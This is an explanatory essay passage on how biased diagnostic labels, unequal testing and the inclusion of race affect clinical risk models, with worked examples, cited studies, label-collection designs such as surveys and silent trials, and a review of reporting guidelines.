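Diagnosis codes alone can't show whether groups differ in illness, detection, or both. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients with the same symptoms, and doctors record 100 diagnoses in one group and 50 in the other. Test orders help explain the difference. If doctors tested 200 patients in the first group and 100 in the second, half of the tests were positive in both, which points to unequal testing. If they tested 200 in each, the positive rates were 50% and 25%, which points to a difference in illness. Both conclusions assume that the tested patients represent the untested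 patients in their own group. Positive-unlabeled methods lose this evidence because they discard negative test results.

The assumption that a person's group does not affect illness can be wrong in the cases that motivate these methods. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* gives the undertesting of women for heart disease as one example. If the same symptoms carry different risks in men and women, DCEM's assumption fails unless the recorded characteristics capture the difference. The hidden Markov model for kidney disease makes a narrower assumption. It lets group affect the onset of disease and the chance of a test, but not how fast the disease progresses.

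A model needs more data if it lets race affect both risk and testing. Balachandar and colleagues fitted such a model and estimated that Black and Asian women had fewer mammograms than their risk warranted. However, the data included so few of these women that the margins of error for both groups included no difference.

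## Whether a model should be given race and other markers of access

Many US clinical formulas used to include a patient's race, and doctors are now dropping it. Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an opinion piece by a physician, says that PREVENT, a heart-risk calculator that leaves out race, became the norm in March 2026. HMP Global Learning Network reports that in June the National Kidney Foundation and US pharmacy organizations called for race-free kidney estimates in decisions about medication.

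Much of the dispute is about what race means and whether it belongs in medicine. Unequal access to care adds a statistical question, and the answer depends on whether unequal access has distorted the labels or the predictors.

### Faulty labels and faulty predictors

In the earlier example of faulty labels, two groups each had a true risk of 10%. A model that used each patient's group predicted a risk of 8% for one group and 5% for the other, which was undertested. A model that didn't use group predicted 6.5% for everyone. If a clinic offers a test to patients with a predicted risk of at least 6%, it will offer the test to everyone if it uses the second model, but to nobody in the undertested group if it uses the first.

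Now suppose the labels are right but a predictor is faulty. Two groups have 1,000 people each, and 200 people in each group have a family history of a certain cancer. People with a family history have a 10% risk of the cancer, and everyone else has a 2% risk. Clinicians record every family history in group 1 but only half of those in group 2.

| | Recorded family history | No recorded family history |
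|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 20 cases in 200 (10%) | 16 cases in 800 (2.0%) |
| Group 2 | 10 cases in 100 (10%) | 26 cases in 900 (2.9%) |
| Both groups together | 30 cases in 300 (10%) | 42 cases in 1,700 (2.5%) |

In group 2, a blank entry sometimes means that nobody asked. A model that isn't given the patient's group predicts a 2.5% risk of cancer for everyone with a blank entry, which is too low for group 2. Adding group makes the prediction right for both groups. But if doctors also diagnosed only half of group 2's cancers, the model would learn a risk of 1.4% for group 2 patients with a blank entry, so adding group would lower their predicted risk when it should raise it.

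### Family history and colorectal cancer

In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) looked for a faulty predictor in real data. They used the Southern Community Cohort Study, which recruited adults in twelve southeastern US states, mostly at community health centers. Their sample was 77,836 people aged 40 to 74, 69% of them Black. The label was colorectal cancer within ten years, taken from follow-up surveys, state cancer registries and death records.

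Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a relative with colorectal cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to answer "don't know" (7.2% against 4.4%). Yet they were slightly more likely to develop the cancer (1.5% against 1.3%).

The researchers built two models with the same basic inputs, including age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. One model also had an indicator for Black race and a term that let family history count differently for Black participants. In the model without race, a reported family history multiplied everyone's odds of cancer by 1.26. In the model with race, it multiplied White participants' odds by 1.80 and Black participants' by 1.02, which is almost no increase. Among people who reported no family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of White participants.

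Adding race hardly improved the model's ranking of participants by risk. The AUC rose from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants and from 0.606 to 0.613 overall. Calibration improved more, because the model without race had underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants'. Adding race would also have flagged more Black participants for screening. They made up 66.1% of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk when the model left out race, and 74.4% when it included race. The increase was similar in the top quarter, tenth and hundredth.

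The explanation is less certain than the result, because missing reports alone would barely weaken family history as a predictor. Suppose 10% of Black participants had an affected relative, which made their risk 1.8 times as high, but only 5.9% reported it. The other 4.1% would raise the average risk of everyone without a reported history by about 3%, so the ratio would fall from 1.80 to 1.74. False reports, such as naming the wrong cancer, would weaken the predictor more, and so would a real difference in how much family history matters. Missing reports also can't account for most of the 1.38, which Zink and colleagues attribute to several causes, including screening, access to care and environment. Race probably helped their model mainly as a proxy for those causes.

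The labels are probably good enough for this purpose, because colorectal cancer eventually causes symptoms, and registries and death records include many cases a clinic would lose track of. If Black participants' cancers still went unrecorded more often, then the true gap is wider than the recorded one, and adding race moved the predictions in the right direction but not far enough. The researchers caution that race may not help a model trained on a biased label.

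### Why deleting the variable is not enough

Deleting race from a model's inputs does not always prevent the bias that comes from its labels. The health-cost algorithm never used race, and it still underrated Black patients' needs. Other inputs also reveal who gets diagnosed. Jeong and colleagues used records such as visits and prescriptions to predict which UK Biobank participants with diabetes-range blood sugar already had a diagnosis. In the tenth of participants with the lowest predicted chance, 20% had one, compared with 98% in the highest tenth. Part of this gap arises because a diagnosis itself leads to visits and prescriptions.

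Deleting those inputs also has a drawback, because they carry information about illness as well as access. When the researchers removed the history of diagnosis codes and all 48 columns on health care use, the gap between models trained on recorded and measured labels narrowed, but mainly because the measured-label model found fewer cases.

Race can likewise stand in for inputs that a model lacks. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) tested this on equations that predict lung function. In a US health survey, adding race to an equation with height reduced the average error for Black participants by 29.5%. When the equation also included sitting height and waist circumference, adding race reduced the error by only 0.9%. In UK Biobank, the reduction from adding race fell only from 47.4% to 40.3% with these measurements, and it was still 24.8% when the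 equation also included immigration status.

### When an extra predictor makes decisions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding a predictor can make a model worse when the label is biased. Developers often assume that an extra predictor can't hurt, because the model will ignore it if it is useless. The paper's main example is bail, where courts want to know who will commit a crime but the data record only who was arrested. Of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one from the more heavily policed neighborhood has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. For the same reason, she is more likely to be arrested again. A model given her neighborhood therefore raises her score when it should lower it.

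More doctor's visits can lead to more recorded illness, just as more police patrols can lead to more recorded crime. Suppose two patients each have three recorded illnesses, but one sees a doctor every month and the other every two years. The first may well be healthier, because the second probably has an illness that was never recorded. But the first is more likely to get a new diagnosis next year.

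Their theorem compares two models trained on the biased label, one with the extra predictor and one without. Let *p* be the prediction with the extra predictor and *Y* the true outcome. Among patients who are otherwise alike,

squared error with the predictor − squared error without it = Var(*p*) − 2 × Cov(*p*, *Y*)

The first term measures how much the extra predictor spreads out the predictions, and the second measures how far that spread follows the truth. Adding a yes-or-no predictor, such as group membership, therefore helps only if the true gap in risk has the same direction as the recorded gap and is more than half as large.

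For example, suppose that in a group of otherwise similar patients, half visit often and have a recorded risk of 16%, while half visit rarely and have a recorded risk of 8%. Without visit frequency as an input, the model predicts 12% for everyone. The errors below are average squared distances from the true risk, in squared percentage points.

| True risk, frequent / rare visitors | Error with visits | Error without visits |
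|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% | 80 | 64 |
| 22% / 18% | 68 | 68 |
| 24% / 16% | 64 | 80 |

If the label differs from the truth only by random noise, more information generally does help.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the argument on the synthetic data released with the health-cost study. They trained two models to predict future cost, one with 150 predictors and one with 128 that left out past costs and demographics. However many places the program had, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic conditions the following year. It also selected more Black patients. The comparison removed costs and demographics together, so it doesn't show what removing race alone would do, and its measure of illness still depended on diagnoses.

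### How much race changes decisions

Better predictions matter only if they change what doctors do. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, measured the difference that including race makes for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. They started from recommended US risk models that use race. To get a prediction without race, they calculated each person's risk under every race and averaged the results, weighted by how common each race is among people who share that person's other characteristics.

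The framework gives 1 unit of benefit for treating or screening someone who has the disease and subtracts *c* for the burden of each intervention. A person with risk *r* can therefore expect to gain *r* − *c*, and a guideline that recommends intervening above a certain risk implies that *c* equals that risk. US guidelines recommend statins, which lower cholesterol, from a risk of 7.5%, so *c* is 0.075. A person with an 8% risk gains only 0.005 units from a statin and loses little if the model overlooks her.

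The predictions without race were far off for some groups. For example, predictions of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer were too low for Black people. But between 95% and 98% of people got the same recommendation with or without race, and most of the others were close to the cutoff. Compared with treating nobody, the model without race gained 388 units per 10,000 people for cardiovascular disease, 11 for breast cancer and 158 for lung cancer. Adding race gained another 2.0, 0.49 and 1.76.

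Including race in a model matters more when treatment is scarce, because the people left out may be far above the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12% could get statins, adding race to the model would gain about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients.

All these figures depend on the model with race being correct, as does the reassuring finding that mistakes cluster near the cutoff. Coots and colleagues warn that adding race may make matters worse if the labels are biased. If doctors diagnose only half of a group's cases, a model with race will predict 7% for a member whose true risk is 14%. She falls below the cutoff and misses a statin worth 0.065 units to her, 13 times as much as it was worth to the person at 8%.

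### The case against race in formulas, and the replies

Some critics would leave race out of a model even if including it made predictions more accurate. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes two of their worries, that doctors will judge patients by their group's average and that using race in formulas makes a social category look biological. It also describes the opposing worry, that less accurate predictions could harm everyone, and minority patients most.

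The standard example is kidney function, which doctors estimate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that including race in the formula raised Black patients' results by about 16%, which delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. Because the formula helps determine who is diagnosed with kidney disease, the race term also affected the labels. Harvard Medical School's *Analysis forecasts effects of new race-free kidney-function testing* projects 434,000 new diagnoses among Black people from a race-free formula. A model trained on records from before and after the switch to that formula might learn that the disease suddenly became more common.

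Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, reply that the race term existed because estimates of kidney function were too low for Black patients without it. Some hospitals gave everyone the figure meant for non-Black patients, which made Black patients look sicker than they probably were and risked overtreating them. A later equation uses cystatin C, another blood marker, instead of race and is roughly accurate for both groups. PREVENT similarly includes a deprivation score for the patient's zip code. Where such replacements are available, they seem to me the strongest answer to both sides, since a better measurement can take the place of race.

 

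Removing race doesn't by itself improve access to care. Stanford's hospitals dropped it from their formula for estimating kidney function in December 2021, and Stanford's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* reports no change in referrals or visits to kidney specialists, for Black patients or anyone else. Including race doesn't always widen disparities, either. A systematic review described by TechTarget found that many clinical tools, including some that use race, reduce them.

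Sometimes nobody can check whether a model is more accurate with race or without it. Lung-function equations estimate how well a patient's lungs would work if they were healthy, which can't be observed in someone who is ill. According to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026), equations with and without race predicted 11 clinical outcomes about equally well. But race is also related to those outcomes, so an equation that ignores it can predict them well even if its estimate of healthy lung function is wrong.

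### What a developer has to know first

Mhasawade and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out when giving a model the patient's group helps. In the simplest diagram, disease causes the label, and the label is biased if group also affects it by another route, such as unequal testing. They consider a model fair if patients with the same score are ill equally often, whatever their group.

A model that meets this standard for the disease also meets it for any unbiased label that the disease causes, so a model that fails it for such a label also fails it for the disease. Meeting it for the label is weaker evidence that the model meets it for the disease, because a noisy label can hide a gap. If the label is biased, a model that meets the standard for the label will generally fail it for the disease.

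The researchers showed this on the synthetic health-cost data. When the model left out race, Black patients had lower costs and more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. Adding race equalized the two groups' costs at the score that triggered a referral, but it widened the gap in chronic conditions. The method needs at least one unbiased label for comparison, and the researchers leave open how to detect bias without one.

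In practice, the developer has to find out whether the group difference arises in the disease, the predictors or the testing.

| Source of the difference | Effect of giving the model group | Evidence for this source |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Better predictions | The difference persists when everyone gets the same test |
| Predictors | Better predictions | A predictor forecasts a measured outcome less well in one group, or the effect of group shrinks as better measurements are added |
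| Testing | The model repeats the underdiagnosis | One group gets fewer tests at the same risk, has more positive results per test, or is diagnosed at later stages |

The most direct evidence comes from a test given to everyone. Coots, Linn and colleagues built diabetes models from age and weight for height, using a US health survey that measured blood sugar. Their label combined the blood test with reported diagnoses. The model without race underestimated risk for Asian people and overestimated it for White people. Since the label depended little on access, unequal testing probably didn't cause these errors, and adding race was justified on accuracy. But 94% of people got the same recommendation with or without race, and adding it raised the overall benefit by only 0.2%.

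Outcomes that need no test, such as death, can still mislead if access to care determined which patients are in the data. A US score for the risk of dying in hospital from heart failure gives Black patients a lower risk. Coots, Linn and colleagues suggest that this may be because patients who already see a cardiologist are more likely to be admitted to specialist care, and Black patients are less likely to see one. The Black patients who were admitted may have been unusually well cared for, so the score could underestimate the risk of Black patients elsewhere.

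People with poor access to care often have both fewer diagnoses and thinner records. If test records and disease stages are available, the hidden Markov correction by Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues can keep a group's effect on disease while removing its effect on testing. Otherwise, the developer can calculate how unequal detection would have to be for adding group membership to make the model worse. If the recorded risks are 8% in one group and 5% in another, adding group membership reduces the squared error only if the true gap is more than 1.5 points, half the recorded gap. If doctors find 80% of the first group's cases, its true risk is 10%, so the second group's must be below 8.5%. For that to be true, doctors must find more than 59% of the second group's cases.

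## Collecting labels that do not depend on access to care

In the last example, a developer had to know whether doctors found more than 59% of the second group's cases before she could decide whether to give the model each patient's group. Nobody can work out the share of cases found from the records alone, because untested patients look the same in them whether they are healthy or ill. She needs either an assumption or a measurement from outside the records.

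Testing even a small random sample greatly narrows the range of possible case counts. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients and its doctors have tested 1,000 of them. Based on the records alone, the other 9,000 could include anywhere from 0 to 9,000 cases. If the clinic tests 300 of them at random and finds 3 cases, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 20 to 260 cases among the 9,000. That range is still wide. It is also valid only if people take the test because the clinic drew their names, and if nearly all of them agree.

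### Where measured labels come from

Research cohorts such as UK Biobank give every participant the same blood tests, which let researchers compare recorded diabetes with measured diabetes. But people choose whether to join. According to *Strategies to Increase Response Rate and Reduce Nonresponse Bias*, only 5.5% of those invited to UK Biobank took part. The rate was lower among men, younger people and people in deprived areas.

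Giving extra weight to the groups that responded least may not fix this, because the people who respond may not resemble the rest of their group. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people invited from a poor neighborhood are ill, and that 3% of the ill and 6% of the healthy accept. The cohort then has 6 ill and 48 healthy people, a disease rate of 11% when the true rate is 20%. Weighting each participant to represent 18 or 19 people from the neighborhood leaves the rate at 11%.

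Household surveys avoid relying on volunteers by drawing addresses at random. *Socio-geographical disparities of obesity and excess weight in adults in Spain* describes the country's survey of COVID-19 infection, for which statisticians drew 1,500 census tracts and up to 24 households in each. The survey included 104,605 people but left out everyone in care homes, hospitals, prisons and convents, so it could not measure infection in some of the places where the virus spread most easily.

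People can also decline to take part in a survey. In a German COVID-19 study, the response rate was 53.7%, and people with less education took part less often, according to *The persuasiveness of different sources of information on the decision to vaccinate*. In a Canadian COVID-19 survey, 25.3% of the adults invited filled in a questionnaire and agreed to share their answers with the country's public health agency. *Association between pre-existing chronic conditions and severity of first SARS-CoV-2 infection symptoms* reports that age, education, income and type of housing were among the characteristics most closely linked to response. Surveys that need blood or urine can lose more people, because some will answer questions but refuse to give a sample. Harling, Copas and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of weighting for sampling and non-response on estimates of STI prevalence*, warn that this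 biases estimates of how common sexually transmitted infections are if the people who refuse have a different risk of infection.

The UK's COVID-19 Infection Survey tested people at home, so nobody had to feel ill, book a test or travel. *Monitoring populations at increased risk for SARS-CoV-2 infection in the community* describes how the Office for National Statistics drew private households at random from address lists and earlier surveys. A study worker visited each home, and everyone aged two or older could take part. Participants swabbed their own nose and throat at every visit. Those who agreed to follow-up had weekly visits for a month and then monthly visits. Staff saw more than 80% of participants each month until March 2021, but only 65% to 78% in the next three months, as some people finished a year and chose not to continue.

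Such a survey can show how many cases ordinary testing misses. Suppose 1% of swabs are positive in a region of a million people, and an infected person tests positive for ten days on average. About 10,000 people are then positive at any time, so about 1,000 become infected each day. If the region's test centers report 400 new cases a day, they find 40% of infections. An analyst could repeat this for each neighborhood and use the results in the Rogan-Gladen formula, but small samples make the estimates imprecise. If the survey took 2,000 swabs in one neighborhood and 20 were positive, an estimated detection rate of 40% could really be anywhere from about 26% to 66%.

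Screening programs invite people by age, regardless of symptoms, and health systems already pay for them. But they cover few diseases, people with poor access to care may not attend, and most participants with a negative result get no further test.

Chart review, in which clinicians read patients' notes, can find diagnoses that nobody coded, but not illness that no clinician noticed. One of the algorithms for cognitive impairment that Kim and colleagues collected used codes, medications and notes, and had an AUC of 0.98 when experts reading the notes decided who was impaired. The models mentioned earlier, scored against cognitive testing or clinical criteria, reached at most 0.72. The inputs and patients differed, so the label explains only part of the gap, but validating a model against charts will probably overstate its accuracy.

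| Source | How people get in | Who tends to be missing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research cohort | They volunteer | Poorer, younger and less healthy people | Assays for everyone |
| Household survey | Random draw of addresses | People in institutions, and those who decline | Home visits or clinic appointments |
| Random tests in a health system | Random draw of registered patients | People who never registered, and those who decline | Many negative tests when the disease is rare |
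| Screening program | Invitation by age | Non-attenders and other age groups | Little extra for the developer |
| Chart review | They already have notes | Ill people whom no clinician recognized | Clinicians' reading time |

### How many tests it takes

If 1% of patients have a disease, a developer who wants 100 confirmed cases has to test about 10,000 randomly chosen patients. She can reduce that number by testing some groups at higher rates, as long as she sets each patient's chance of selection in advance and keeps it above zero.

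Suppose a health system has 100,000 patients, of whom 1,000 are ill. An existing model has sorted them into high and low predicted risk. Doctors have undertested one group of 15,000 people, so the model underestimates that group's risk. As a result, the few members it rates as high-risk are sicker than other high-risk patients.

| Patients | Number | True rate | Tests | Cases found | Weight per case | Estimated cases |
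|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tested, high predicted risk | 10,000 | 4% | 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Well-tested, low predicted risk | 75,000 | 0.48% | 3,125 | 15 | 24 | 360 |
| Undertested, high predicted risk | 1,000 | 10% | 250 | 25 | 4 | 100 |
| Undertested, low predicted risk | 14,000 | 1% | 2,000 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1% | 6,375 | 100 | | 1,000 |

Each row's weight is its number of patients divided by its number of tests. With 6,375 tests instead of 10,000, the developer still finds 100 cases, and 45 of them come from the undertested group, where random testing would have found about 24. The weighted total also matches the true number of cases.

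This is inverse-probability weighting without its weakest part, which is guessing why a doctor ordered a test. The developer doesn't have to guess because she drew the names herself. The estimate of the total would be slightly less precise, varying by chance about a fifth more than with 10,000 random tests, because each of the 15 cases in the second row stands for 24.

She could find 100 cases with only 2,200 tests if she sampled just the 11,000 high-risk patients. But half of the ill people have a low predicted risk, so they could not be selected. Weighting the results could not correct for their absence, and she would learn nothing about the cases the existing model misses.

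The developer knows each person's chance of being invited, but must still estimate how likely people are to accept. *Population-based correlates of COVID-19 infection*, a household study in the Dallas–Fort Worth area, based its weights on the inverse of each address's chance of selection, then adjusted them for households that didn't respond. It used separate weights for the questionnaires and the test results. An advisory board of 32 people from local organizations, including churches and groups serving minorities, met monthly and helped publicize the study in low-income communities. This kind of outreach may improve the labels more than a better adjustment afterwards.

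### When the model decides who gets tested

Once a hospital uses a model to choose patients for testing, the model's predictions influence the labels that the next version learns from. Suppose two groups are equally large and equally ill, but past records show cases in a ratio of 8 to 5. A hospital with 1,000 tests a year divides them in that ratio, giving 615 to the first group and 385 to the second. One test in ten is positive in each group, so the hospital records 62 cases in the first group and 38 in the second, which is again about 8 to 5. A model trained on these records makes the same prediction, and the next year's testing reproduces the same ratio.

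If the clinic instead gives all its tests to the group with the higher predicted risk, it records no cases in the other group, and the retrained model will rate that group as almost free of the disease. Real hospitals are less extreme, because patients turn up with obvious symptoms and doctors overrule software. In the proportional version, a developer could notice that tests are positive equally often in both groups, which suggests that the groups are equally ill. She can make that comparison only while both groups still get tests.

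Few hospitals may be checking for these distortions. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI tools in clinical use, found limited direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt or retire their models in routine practice.

One remedy, which machine-learning researchers call exploration, is to reserve some tests for people the model would not have chosen. In the simplest version, a program follows its current best estimate most of the time and chooses at random in a small, fixed share of cases. Because the hospital knows the probability of each choice, it can estimate from its own records how a different testing policy would have worked. *AI as an intervention* recommends this method, called off-policy evaluation, before trials that affect patients.

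Suppose 10% of the people a model selects for testing are ill, compared with 1% of everyone else. A hospital that moves 50 of its 1,000 yearly tests to randomly chosen people the model did not select would find 4.5 fewer cases on average. It would find only about half a case among those 50 people, so a single hospital would learn very little in a year. Twenty hospitals that pooled the results of their random tests could expect about ten cases.

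A cheaper design adds random testing only for patients just below the cutoff. If a hospital tests everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%, it could also test a random share of patients between 8% and 10%. If 9% of those patients turn out to be ill in one group and 18% in another, the model's predictions are about right for the first group and half what they should be for the second. Little is lost by testing these patients because, according to Coots and colleagues, a person just below the cutoff gains almost as much from a test as a person just above it. But this design gives no information about patients to whom the model wrongly assigns a very low risk.

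The objections to exploration are mostly ethical. Each test given to someone chosen at random is one that a patient more likely to have the disease does not get. The people chosen also undergo a test that a doctor would not have ordered, which is a minor burden for a blood sample but not for a biopsy or a tube in the heart's arteries. Some will get false alarms, and some will be treated for harmless tumors. Testing an undertested group more heavily puts more of these burdens on people whom the health system has served badly. They also get tests they lacked, but they benefit only if somebody pays for their treatment too. Adebamowo and colleagues propose that ethics reviewers ask whether affected communities can contest or shape such uses of data and share in the benefits.

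Withholding results is harder to defend in a clinic than in a research cohort. Researchers could measure delays in diabetes diagnosis because UK Biobank did not give participants their HbA1c results. A hospital that found high blood sugar in its patients would have to tell them, so its later records would no longer show what happens without the test.

These objections seem weakest for cheap, safe tests for treatable diseases, and for exploration that only adds tests. They are strongest for invasive procedures, where hospitals may have to use later outcomes, such as death, as labels.

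### Recording predictions without showing them

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, a hospital runs a model on its current patients but hides the predictions from clinicians. The labels collected during that period don't depend on the model's advice, so the hospital can use them as a baseline to check whether testing has fallen for any group after deployment.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* gives an example from Britain's National Health Service. Radiologists and other clinicians could not see the AI system's output, which the researchers reviewed afterwards. Because the trial changed nothing for patients, the hospital trust's governance teams could approve it as a service evaluation.

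A silent trial still takes its outcomes from ordinary care. Suppose a model silently flags 200 patients. Doctors, acting on their own judgment, test 80 of them and find 40 cases. If the hospital counts the other 120 as healthy, the model's positive predictive value is 20%, but the true figure could be as high as 80%. Those 120 patients matter most because the hospital wants the model to find people doctors overlook. If the hospital tested a random 30 of them and found 6 cases, it could estimate 24 cases among the 120 and a positive predictive value of 32%. The trial would no longer be silent for those 30 patients.

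*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported AUC or similar measures, but far fewer checked the model's output against patients' actual condition on site, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. The trials had no formal guidelines to follow, which Lana Tikhomirov, one of the reviewers, calls concerning in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). McCradden, London and colleagues also see a major gap in local evidence on how well, safely and equitably AI products work, in *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025).

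Silent trials also raise an ethical problem, because if a hidden prediction is right, the hospital has a warning that nobody acts on. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that this complicates informed consent and equipoise, the principle that researchers should be genuinely unsure which arm of a trial is better for patients. A long silent trial of a model already supported by good evidence is therefore hard to justify, while a short one at a new hospital is much easier to justify.

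### What reporting standards require

Three recent sets of guidelines deal with how researchers obtain outcome labels. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists what authors should report about a prediction model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for judging a model's quality and risk of bias. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the STANDING Together recommendations, 18 for people who document datasets and 11 for people who use them.

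Applying the guidelines to the earlier example of two equally ill groups, whose recorded disease rates were 8% and 5%, shows the gaps. Suppose a developer searched everyone's records with one list of codes and counted anyone without a listed code as healthy.

| Item | Requirement | A truthful answer |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI 8a | State "whether the method of outcome assessment is consistent across sociodemographic groups" | Yes, the code list was the same |
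| TRIPOD+AI 11 | Describe how missing data were handled | No labels were missing |
| PROBAST+AI 3.2 | "Were outcomes defined and assessed in a similar way for all participants?" | Yes |
| PROBAST+AI 4.3 | Judge the handling of missing or censored data | No labels were missing |
| STANDING Together 1.3e | Report differences between groups in the availability of data, with likely causes | The second group had fewer tests |
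| STANDING Together 1.3f | "Highlight labels that are at high risk of bias" | Diagnosis codes stand in for disease |

The phrase "method of outcome assessment" allows a lenient reading, though a strict reviewer could take it to include whether anyone ordered a test, and would then reject the first and third answers. Collins and colleagues also want authors to describe "any known health inequalities between sociodemographic groups" and to report differences in outcomes and missing data between groups. A developer who reports rates of 8% and 5% has complied, and readers may conclude that the second group is healthier.

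Alderman and colleagues come closest to addressing the problem. In explaining item 1.3e of their recommendations, they use the example of an ethnic group with fewer scan results and list barriers to health care among the possible causes. For missing data, they give the example of poor patients who can't afford to travel to appointments. They leave funders and regulators to decide whether to make the recommendations compulsory.

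Studies follow even the less demanding guidelines unevenly. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* checked 28 studies of cancer patients against TRIPOD+AI and found that they met 60% of its requirements on average. All 28 defined their outcome, but few reported much about whether the people who assessed it were blind to other information. Defining the outcome also doesn't show who had a chance to receive the diagnosis.

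Regulators' rules are less specific about labels. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to examine their data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The feedback loop in testing fits that description, but the Act doesn't prescribe a way to measure it. In the United States, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, a hospital's ethics board must decide before a silent trial whether the software is a medical device under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. The board also requires a check for bias across patient groups, which a developer could do entirely with recorded labels. *Transforming sepsis management* cites evaluations that found prospective clinical trials supported fewer than 10% of FDA-approved AI devices.

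None of the three sets of guidelines explicitly requires developers to report testing rates by group among patients at similar risk, or the share of tests that were positive in each group. Nor do they require developers to report how many "healthy" labels rest on a negative test and how many on the absence of any test, or whether an earlier model influenced who was tested. A developer with access to test orders could report most of this without testing anyone. Adebamowo and colleagues propose that reviewers ask researchers such questions before approving a study, since a label "may record undertesting rather than disease". They offer ten prompts, and to limit the burden they reserve full review for studies that make claims about areas such as subgroups, equity or clinical use.
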